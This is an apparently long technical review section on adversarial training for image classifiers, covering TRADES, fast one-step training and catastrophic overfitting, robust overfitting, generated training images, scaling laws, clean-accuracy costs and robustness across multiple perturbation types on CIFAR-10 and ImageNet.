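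min_θ E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_{‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f(x), f(x′)) ].

The first term is ordinary training on the clean image. The second compares the network's output on the altered image with its output on the clean one, without using the true label. PGD now searches for the x′ that makes these two outputs differ most. It has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the clean image, because at x itself the outputs are identical and the gradient is zero. The number 1/λ sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy.

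Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this setting on CIFAR-10 with a mid-sized network and a budget of 0.031. With 1/λ at 0.1, clean accuracy was 91.3% and accuracy under PGD was 26.5%. With 1/λ at 1, they were 87.0% and 44.7%, and with 1/λ at 5, they were 81.7% and 50.6%.

They also give a theoretical example of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Points lie on a line, and their labels alternate in strips of width ε. A classifier that labels every point correctly has a robust error of 100%, because a perturbation within the budget can always move a point into the next strip. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of 50%. But these perturbations also change the true label, which the usual definition of an adversarial example rules out. The example shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not that they must for photographs. The CIFAR-10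 measurements are better evidence that they conflict in practice, at least with this method.

### One-step training and its sudden collapse

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into generating the attacks, so developers have long tried to replace PGD with the one-step fast gradient sign method. Early attempts produced networks that withstood one-step attacks but failed against PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made the one-step method work at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255 by starting from a random point within the limit and taking a step of 10/255, then clipping the result back to the limit.

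This method trained a classifier to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, while the original PGD recipe took more than 80 hours. Most of the speedup came from general improvements to training, such as lower-precision arithmetic and a better schedule for the size of the weight updates. With the same improvements, PGD training reached the same accuracy in 17 minutes.

The recipe was sensitive to the random start and the step size. With the random start and a step of 10/255, accuracy under PGD was 46.1%. Without the random start, or with a step of 16/255, it was 0.0%, even though clean accuracy was about 85%. Wong and colleagues called this failure catastrophic overfitting.

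*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) documents one such collapse. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% within a single epoch. Accuracy under the one-step attack used in training jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so a developer who tested only with that attack would have seen a sudden improvement.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) had already explained how this can happen. A network can achieve a low loss on one-step examples either by becoming robust or by making its loss so sharply curved near each image that the gradient there points in a useless direction. In the second case, the network has learned gradient masking, and the training attack produces weak examples that are easy to classify.

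In a network trained for ImageNet, a one-step attack gave an error rate of 26.6%, only slightly above the 22.0% on clean images. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient raised the error rate to 64.8%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the curvature by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby. They used the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. During the collapse, the average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05. The same thing happened in a network with only four filters, where they found that one filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified noise. Switching that filter off raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks.

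Wong and colleagues had thought the random start worked by making the training examples more varied. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran PGD training with every pixel change forced to the full +ε or −ε, which removed most of that variety. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training. Their simpler explanation is that a random start followed by clipping shortens the total change on average, and a gradient predicts the loss better over a short distance. One-step training with no random start and a shorter step of 7/255 did almost as well as Wong and colleagues' method, at 45.4% against 45.6%, when they stopped both early.

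The random start therefore postpones the problem. Accuracy fell to 0% again once the budget reached 10/255. The collapse can also return with longer training. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed it from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

A more direct remedy is GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion built from their measurement. It adds the penalty

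1 − cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y))

to the loss, where η is a random change within the budget. This keeps the loss nearly linear around each image, so that one step remains a good attack. It prevented the collapse even at a budget of 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain one-step training, which gives back much of the time saved.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a fix that takes less computation. Training switches to PGD for a few batches when the collapse begins, then returns to one-step training. Later methods start from changes saved in earlier epochs, or use larger changes and skip the clipping. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews several of these methods and concludes that they still do not adequately explain why the collapse happens.

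### Training on examples from other models

Another way to stop a network from weakening its own training attack is to generate the examples on a different network. Tramèr and colleagues call this ensemble adversarial training because the examples come from several networks, though the result is still a single classifier. They train several ordinary networks and freeze them. For each batch, they pick either one of the frozen networks or the network in training, generate one-step examples against it, and replace half the batch with them. Examples often transfer between networks, so those from the frozen networks are still useful attacks, and the new network's weights don't affect their strength.

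"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" tested its largest ImageNet network on adversarial examples made with models that had not been used in its training. Each pixel could change by at most 16/256 of its range. The network's error rate under the strongest attack was 27.0%, compared with 34.5% after ordinary one-step adversarial training and 44.4% with no defence. The defence lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point. The network also came first among 70 submissions in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers had no access to the models they were attacking.

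The defence did much worse when the attacker had access to the defended network. Iterative attacks and one-step attacks with a random start succeeded about as often as they had against ordinary one-step adversarial training. Because the source network is frozen, the examples it supplies don't get weaker during training, but they also don't adapt to the new network's weak points. PGD examples do adapt, because they are computed against the current weights.

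Cascade training uses stronger examples from another model. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports that iterative examples transfer well between networks that have already had some adversarial training. The developer therefore trains one defended network, generates iterative examples on it, and adds them to the training data for a second network. The second network otherwise trains on one-step examples, which take less computation to generate. An extra penalty keeps its internal representation of an altered image close to its representation of the clean image.

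When Athalye and colleagues tested this method at half the usual budget, it kept only 15% accuracy, compared with over 70% for PGD training. The methods differ in more than the source of their examples, so the gap does not isolate the effect of using another model. It does suggest that combining one-step examples with iterative examples from another model is a poor substitute for running PGD against the current weights.

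### Robust overfitting

Networks can gradually overfit during PGD training. In ordinary training, developers can usually continue until a network has memorised its training images without harming its accuracy on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that this is not true of adversarial training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, in which the size of the weight updates drops sharply after 100 epochs. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after that drop, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on adversarial versions of the training images kept falling. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, further training reduced robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%.

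They call this robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it is gradual and can happen even when the attack used in training works properly. The network learns to resist attacks on the images it has seen, but that resistance carries over less and less to new images. GradAlign prevents catastrophic overfitting, but it did not prevent robust overfitting in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests.

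The standard remedy is early stopping. The developer holds back some training images, attacks them with PGD during training, and keeps the weights that classified the attacked images best. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 images and compared early stopping with other common remedies on a smaller network. The table shows their results as robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255, converted from error rates.

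| Remedy | Best point in training | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-back images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Penalty on absolute weights (ℓ1) | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Penalty on squared weights (ℓ2) | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout (masking part of each image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images) | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra images labelled by another classifier | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Early stopping uses held-back images to select the final model. Only the extra images clearly raised the best result, and early stopping was still necessary with them because robust accuracy varied widely from one epoch to the next.

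Early stopping also accounts for most of the apparent advantage of TRADES. Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6% robust accuracy for a large network, against 47.0% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% with plain PGD training by stopping at the best point. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy dropped from 55.9% to 49.4%. TRADES still lets developers directly set the balance between accuracy and stability, and its second term can use images without labels.

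### Adding generated images

The gain from extra images suggests a shortage of data, which developers now make up for with images from diffusion models, networks that turn random noise into realistic pictures by removing the noise in many small steps. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters…*, describe adversarial training with such images as the state of the art on visual data sets. They trained their own networks with TRADES, and for one group they added a million generated images, twenty times the 50,000 real training images in CIFAR-10.

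The generated images are ordinary pictures of frogs, ships and trucks, not adversarial examples. The developer makes them before training, mixes them with the real ones, and labels each by asking the generator for a particular class or by running an ordinary classifier on the result. The generated images can be stored and reused, but the training loop attacks each one afresh with PGD against the current weights every time it appears in a batch, as it does with real images. Generated images probably help because the network sees each picture less often and has less chance to memorise it. With TRADES, a wrong label on a generated image does limited harm, since it affects only the accuracy term.

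## How much robustness does adversarial training buy, and at what cost?

In 2018, the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier at a budget of 8/255 was the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Its accuracy was about 47% under PGD attacks and 44.0% when later tested with AutoAttack. By July 2026, the top entry on the RobustBench leaderboard had reached 75.28% (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). The table shows the main steps in between, all measured with AutoAttack.

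| Year | Main change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD training on CIFAR-10 alone | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Half a million unlabelled photographs | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Larger networks and averaged weights | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images and a larger network | 73.7% |
| 2024 | MeanSparse, a filter on the network's internal features | 75.3% |

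Extra images account for much of the rise. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020), which set that year's record, reached only 57.2% without them. The 73.71% network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The network trained on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million distinct generated images, with one real CIFAR-10 image mixed in for every seven generated ones. Its clean accuracy is 93.68%.

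RobustBench had no model newer than 2024 when Bunzel surveyed it, but Wang (2026) reports a higher figure in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*. Wang gave the network of Bartoldson and colleagues a new final classifier, which raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% in the same test and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. The new classifier compares each image with a typical example of every class, computed partly from the other images in the batch. Wang acknowledges that this obfuscates gradients, and so also attacked smoother substitutes and added a black-box search. The gain is still provisional, because such designs have often failed under better attacks.

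The leaderboard scores are upper bounds too, because developers can measure an adversarially trained network's robustness only against known attacks (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*).

### ImageNet

Researchers usually test ImageNet classifiers with a perturbation budget of 4/255, half that used for CIFAR-10, so scores on the two data sets are not comparable. In October 2022, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues) claimed the record with a robust accuracy of 38.61%. The top leaderboard entry in Bunzel's survey reaches 62.12%, with a clean accuracy of 78.80%.

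*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported a better result than that entry, with 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.9% on clean images. The network has a billion weights and was trained mostly on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. These images have no class labels, so the network was trained to match each attacked image to its own caption.

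To reduce the computation, Wang and colleagues did most of the training on shrunken images with a weak attack of one or two steps, then finished with a much shorter stage at full resolution with three-step attacks. In a trial with a smaller network, the final stage raised accuracy under PGD from 39.3% to 52.5%. The full run took about 12 times the computation of the previous best model. They estimate that training at full resolution with strong attacks throughout would have taken 20 times as much computation as their run.

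A larger network helped little without more data. Moving from the middle-sized network to the next size up added 0.2 points of robust accuracy when both trained on ImageNet's standard 1.28 million images, and 2.2 points when both trained on a version of ImageNet ten times as large.

### How far could more computation go?

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation even for tiny images. Bartoldson and colleagues count a single pass of the images through the network as one unit of work. An ordinary training step takes three units, while their adversarial step takes 27, or nine times as much. The ten-step attack takes 21 of these, and computing the TRADES loss and its gradient takes the other six. The 73.71% network sorts 32 by 32 pixel images into ten classes, and training it took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, about a thirtieth of what the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama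 needed.

To find out what still more computation would achieve, Bartoldson and colleagues derived scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from the resources put into it. They trained eight sizes of network, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied image quality by running the generators for fewer or more steps. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is zero when generated images match real ones statistically, and their seven image sets ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. Nearly every image appeared only once in a training run, so the results reflect the value of new images rather than repeated ones.

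For a network with N weights and D training images of perfect quality, their main formula is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48.

The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow, but the constant 0.48 remains. A straight line fitted to their results converts this loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 L.

With unlimited weights and images, L falls to 0.48 and accuracy levels off at about 90%. With images from the best real generator in the study, which had an FID of 1.65, L falls only to about 0.56 and accuracy levels off nearer 84%.

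The remaining terms shrink slowly. For the record network, with 366 million weights and 500 million images, they are about 0.06 and 0.08, so the formula predicts a loss of about 0.70 and an accuracy of about 74%, close to what the network achieved. Doubling both the weights and the images would quadruple the computation, and the formula predicts a gain of about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

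Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they put near 90%, would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect training images. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for their record, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors.

The 90% ceiling is a long extrapolation from networks that score below 80%. An alternative formula that fits the poorest images better has a constant of 0.52, which the same conversion turns into a ceiling of about 87%. Both formulas describe only one type of network and one training method, so a better method could have a different ceiling.

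The laws were more immediately useful for deciding how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. Under these laws, the two should grow at roughly the same rate, which means the previous record holder's network was too large for its data set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third of the size on more images. It scored 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher than the previous record.

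### Some attacked images no longer show their class

One explanation for a ceiling below 100% is that attacks change the true class of some images, although they are usually assumed not to. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 images that AutoAttack had made their best network misclassify. Three members of the research team labelled each attacked image, rated their confidence as low or high, and later labelled the clean versions. The language model GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

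The three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average. Assuming they would also have correctly labelled the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling in the scaling law. GPT-4 labelled 44% of the attacked images correctly, which gives 85.31% by the same calculation.

The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers identified it, or if one identified it with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. Some showed nothing recognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced what looked like an object from another class, and most of the labellers made the same mistake as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated robust accuracy for people to 96.46%.

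So a budget of 8/255 appears to be too large for some CIFAR-10 images, and the benchmark slightly understates how robust the best classifiers are. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because the study had only three human participants, all from the team that built the network. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions, so perhaps three of the 9.5 points that people lost were not caused by the attack. Even after the correction, the network is 17 points behind the people, though this comparison favours the people because the attack targeted only the network.

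People and a robust network can be fooled by the same image and still classify images differently. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently assigned to different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each of the four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with individual people about half the time. The design guarantees that average, because a person who sides with one classifier disagrees with the other, but a classifier that saw images as people do would have agreed with them more often than the rest did. A fairer comparison uses 17 robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

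### The loss of accuracy on clean images

Developers usually report a robust classifier's clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary classifier would score. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The models cover three data sets, including CIFAR-100, which has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes with only 600 images each. The table gives each group's average clean accuracy and how many percentage points it falls short of three baselines: the best ordinary classifier on record, the median ordinary classifier, and one with the same or a similar architecture.

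| Data set and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Below the best | Below the median | Below a matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 |

The loss in clean accuracy is smallest for the mildest perturbation budget and largest for the data set with many classes and few examples of each. It looks bigger when expressed as errors. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier gets 6.4% of clean images wrong, while the best ordinary one gets 0.5% wrong, so a user who never faces an attacker would see about 13 times as many mistakes.

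The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company deciding whether to use a robust classifier should compare it with the most accurate one available. But the best ordinary classifier may also have a newer design or more training data, so the accuracy gap can include much more than the effect of adversarial training. A researcher who wants to isolate that effect should use an ordinary classifier with a matched architecture. On ImageNet, this removes more than half of the 17.9-point gap.

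The choice of baseline can determine whether a robust classifier appears to lose clean accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier against ℓ2 changes scores 95.51% on clean images, which is 0.17 points above its matched baseline and 4 points below the best ordinary classifier. Nobody had published a score for an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture, so Bunzel's baseline was a much smaller network from the same family. The apparent gain probably reflects the difference in size.

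Bunzel had to use such substitutes for 94 of the 184 models that have a matched baseline. Some of the substitutes for CIFAR-100 look wrong. The leading classifier there has 75.13% clean accuracy and a reported gap of 20.21 points, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. That is the substitute's score on CIFAR-10, and far above the 80.75% that a similar network reaches on CIFAR-100. The 17.5-point average is therefore probably too high. With only exact matches counted, the average loss is 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and between 4.0 and 8.5 points on the other three benchmarks.

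### Is the loss unavoidable?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) constructs a problem that no classifier can solve both accurately and robustly, however much data it has. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature, and many weak features, say 10,000. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. Each weak feature equals 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

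A single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to 0.01 and leaves the signal at 0.03, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on the weak features. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can move every weak feature that far against the label, which changes the average signal from 0.03 to −0.03 and reduces accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

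No cleverer combination of the features escapes the problem. Suppose a classifier has 99% clean accuracy:

1. It makes mistakes on at most 1% of all inputs. The strong feature is misleading on 5% of them, so the classifier must get at least four fifths of those right by trusting the weak features instead.
2. The attacker takes an input with a correct strong feature and reverses the signal in its weak features. The result looks exactly like a clean input from the opposite class whose strong feature is misleading.
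3. The classifier must trust the weak features in at least four fifths of such cases, so it now gives the wrong answer.
4. It therefore withstands the attack on at most a fifth of the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is correct, or 19% of all inputs. Any success on the other 5% would require extra mistakes on clean inputs, which would lower this limit by more than it added.

The trade-off in this example depends on how the features were chosen. The weak features must be more reliable together than the strong one, and the attacker must be able to reverse all of them within the budget. Experiments are needed to determine whether photographs meet these conditions.

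### Robustness needs more data

Part of the loss may come from too few training examples, which developers can address. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a problem where a perfect robust classifier exists but is hard to learn. One class has a template of d values, each +1 or −1, and the other has the same template with the signs reversed. Each input is its class's template plus heavy random noise.

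With d = 10,000 and noise with a standard deviation of 6, a simple learner can use a single labelled example as its estimate of the template. It classifies a new input by multiplying it by the estimate value by value and summing the products. The estimate is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels over 10,000 values, so the learner is right about 99.7% of the time.

An attacker who can change each value by 0.25 removes this advantage. As with the linear classifier described earlier, the attack lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. The noise in the estimate has made those weights large, so the attack subtracts about 12,100 from a score that averages 10,000, and accuracy drops to about 28%. If the learner averages ten examples instead, most of the noise disappears. The attack subtracts only about 4,300, and accuracy stays above 99.9%.

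Schmidt and colleagues proved that this weakness extends beyond one simple learner. In their version of the problem, one example is enough for high clean accuracy, but the number that any learning method needs for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of d. But in another of their examples, where each value is either +1 or −1, a classifier that first rounds its inputs needs hardly any extra data. MNIST digits, whose pixels are mostly black or white, resemble that case more than CIFAR-10 photographs do.

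This fits results on CIFAR-10, where adding generated images, up to hundreds of millions of them, kept improving robust accuracy. It could also explain robust overfitting.

### Can developers reduce the trade-off?

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that a classifier of photographs can be both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes and found that the closest pair was about 0.21 apart. An attacker could turn two images into the same picture only if they were within 0.063 of each other, which is twice the usual perturbation limit. A classifier that is accurate and robust on all these images therefore exists, but current training methods don't produce it. The argument covers only the images in the data set, so it can't rule out that an altered image of a horse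 looks like a dog to people, as happened in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to the training objective. The usual objective trains the classifier to give the same output everywhere within the perturbation budget, even where the correct class probabilities change. They propose an objective that lets the output follow those changes, so that a perfectly accurate classifier would also count as perfectly robust.

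The measured trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy has shrunk but not disappeared. In Bunzel's data, the average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for models published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the robust system with the highest clean accuracy, which mixes a robust classifier with an accurate one, still scores 4.27 points below the best ordinary classifier on clean images.

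The large-scale ImageNet experiments by Wang and colleagues give the clearest evidence that more data and larger networks can improve both clean and robust accuracy. Between their smallest and second-largest training runs, clean accuracy rose from 73.0% to 83.3% and accuracy under PGD rose from 52.5% to 68.2%. Their best network has a clean accuracy of 83.9%, which is 7.1 points below the best ordinary ImageNet classifier in Bunzel's survey. The top leaderboard entry is 12.2 points below that classifier.

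## Does adversarial training protect against attacks it has not seen?

Adversarial training usually protects well against a new search method that stays within the perturbation budget used in training. Against kinds of change that this budget never allowed, such as rotating the picture, shifting its colours or laying a visible pattern over it, the protection ranges from substantial to almost none.

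If PGD training has worked, a new search method finds few additional errors within the same budget, because training has already lowered the worst loss there. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ1 changes, where the budget limits the total size of all changes to the image. The network's accuracy was 66.6% under the attack used in training. When they added two attacks not used in training and counted an image as robust only if all three failed, accuracy fell only slightly, to 66.2%.

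The exceptions are networks that have learned to mask their gradients. One-step training can cause this, and Talluri cites evidence that TRADES can too, with some batch sizes, learning rates and stability weights.

### The geometry of unequal norms

Robustness to one kind of change guarantees robustness to another only if the first budget allows every change that the second allows. The images within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 form a box around the original in 3,072 dimensions, and the images within an ℓ2 budget form a ball. The largest ball that fits inside the box has a radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, because changing a single value by more than that leaves the box. The usual ℓ2 test budget is 0.5, about 16 times as large, so an ℓ2 attacker could change a single value by half its range.

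The ball, which has radius 0.5, does not contain the box either, because the box's corners, where every value has changed by 8/255, are 1.74 from the original. The largest box that fits inside the ball lets each value change by only 0.5/√3072 ≈ 0.009, or about 2.3/255.

Measured protection is much better than this guarantee implies. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained one CIFAR-10 network on each budget and tested both networks on twelve kinds of attack. The table shows some of the accuracies.

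| Test | Trained on ℓ∞, 8/255 | Trained on ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.5% | 91.1% |
| ℓ∞ changes, 8/255 | 51.0% | 29.4% |
| ℓ2 changes, 0.5 | 59.4% | 70.0% |
| Colour shifts (ReColor) | 56.3% | 33.7% |
| Artificial snow | 36.8% | 24.6% |
| Small shifts of pixel positions (StAdv) | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Worst of all twelve attacks for each image | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The ℓ∞-trained network came within 11 points of the ℓ2-trained network against ℓ2 changes. One likely reason is that most ℓ2 changes are spread over many values. A random change with an ℓ2 size of 0.5 exceeds 8/255, the limit used in ℓ∞ training, at only one or two of the 3,072 values. A deliberate attack is less evenly spread, but much of it probably still falls within that limit.

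Neither network withstood StAdv, which moves pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness directly. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some pixel values by 1, which is 32 times the ℓ∞ limit, but the picture looks almost the same to a person.

Training against one type of attack can also help against a second type even when the reverse is not true. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment that briefly trained an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network on each of 21 attacks separately. Training on norm-limited changes helped against most "semantic" attacks, which alter properties such as colour or position, but training on most semantic attacks made the network less robust to norm-limited changes.

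Adversarial training can work less well when an attack uses a different budget, even in the same norm. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that training at a small budget fails against larger changes, while training at a large budget lowers accuracy on clean images and under small changes.

### Training on several kinds of change

The obvious remedy is to include every expected kind of change in training. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to do this. Both generate one adversarial example of each kind for every training image. The average strategy trains on all of them, and the worst-case strategy trains only on the one with the highest loss:

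average: (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, Aᵢ(x), y)

worst case: maxᵢ L(θ, Aᵢ(x), y)

Here Aᵢ(x) is the example that attack i produces from the image x. The worst-case strategy trains the classifier against an attacker who picks the most damaging kind of change for each image. The matching test score is union accuracy, the share of images the classifier labels correctly under every kind of attack.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that some kinds of change can be mutually exclusive, so that robustness to one implies vulnerability to the other. They used the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, where an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reverse the signal in the 10,000 weak features but cannot flip the single strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature, but reversing the weak ones would take a budget of 600. The proof compares the two attacks:

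1. The ℓ∞ attacker takes an input labelled +1 and reverses its weak features. The strong feature still usually points to +1, while the weak ones point to −1.
2. The ℓ1 attacker takes an input labelled −1 and flips its strong feature. Again, the strong feature usually points to +1 and the weak ones to −1.
3. The altered inputs have exactly the same distribution in both cases, so no classifier can tell them apart. An answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other.
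4. The same argument works with the labels swapped. The classifier's accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to 100%, and their average is 50%, no better than guessing.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% under the first attack and 5% under the second, while one that averages the weak features scores 0.1% under the first and 99.9% under the second. Tramèr and Boneh proved a slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts. The rotations and shifts can hide the strong feature by moving it among the weak ones.

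The conflict was much milder on the photographs in CIFAR-10 than in this artificial problem. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual size, and an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
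| Both, average strategy | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, worst-case strategy | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If resisting one attack did not conflict with resisting the other, a single network could match both specialists and reach a union accuracy of up to 66.2%. The worst-case strategy fell 5.1 points short of that figure. Both jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so the shortfall appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised more because they failed to find features that resist both attacks.

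The worst-case strategy also worked for ℓ∞ changes together with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. It raised union accuracy from 8.7% with ℓ∞ training alone to 65.7%. But an attack that combined a partial rotation with a smaller ℓ∞ change reduced accuracy to 56.0%.

Blending ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes did less damage, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Against a linear classifier, such a blend is no more effective than the stronger of the two changes alone, because its effect on the score is a weighted average of their separate effects.

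The results on MNIST were worse, although its digits are much simpler. Networks trained on a single type of change reached 91.1% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes, 78.5% against ℓ1 and 71.8% against ℓ2, but the best network trained on all three had a union accuracy of only 52.4%. Part of the cause was gradient masking. The networks learned to ignore any brightness below 0.3, which was the ℓ∞ budget. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an ℓ∞ attacker cannot raise them past this threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can raise a few pixels well past it, but the gradient at a black pixel gives no useful information about which ones to change. The network trained only on ℓ∞ changes kept 78.1% accuracy under an ℓ2 version of PGD, but only 14.0% under an attack that uses no gradients.

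Running every attack on every image also makes training slower. Multi steepest descent, the method in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), builds one adversarial example per image instead of several. At each PGD step, it tries an update for each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

Later gains have been modest. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) routes each image among several expert networks, which raised union accuracy over the three norms from 15.2% with multi steepest descent to 18.2% on CIFAR-100, and from 35.8% to 39.7% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. These scores are not directly comparable with the "union" scores in *Generalist++* (2025), which are averages of two accuracies.

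### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, none of which had trained on all nine kinds of attack used in the test. Each attack was run at 20 strengths. The attacks were changes limited by each of the three norms, colour shifts, two kinds of spatial distortion, two kinds of change to the compressed form of an image, and changes limited by a measure of perceived similarity.

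Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the benchmark compares each classifier with a specialist, a small network trained on exactly the attack in question:

competitiveness ratio = 100 × (classifier's accuracy) / (specialist's accuracy).

A classifier with 30% accuracy under an attack where the specialist has 60% therefore scores 50. A network trained on all three norms with extra data had the best average score over all the attacks, 67.8. A network trained only on ℓ2 changes, but with a million generated images, came second with 65.4.

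The worst-case scores, each a classifier's lowest ratio on any attack, were far lower, and the best was 3.3. A specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so even this classifier labelled at most 3.3% of images correctly under its worst attack. A classifier that always answered "frog" would be right 10% of the time, so its ratio would be at least 10 and it would rank first on worst-case score.

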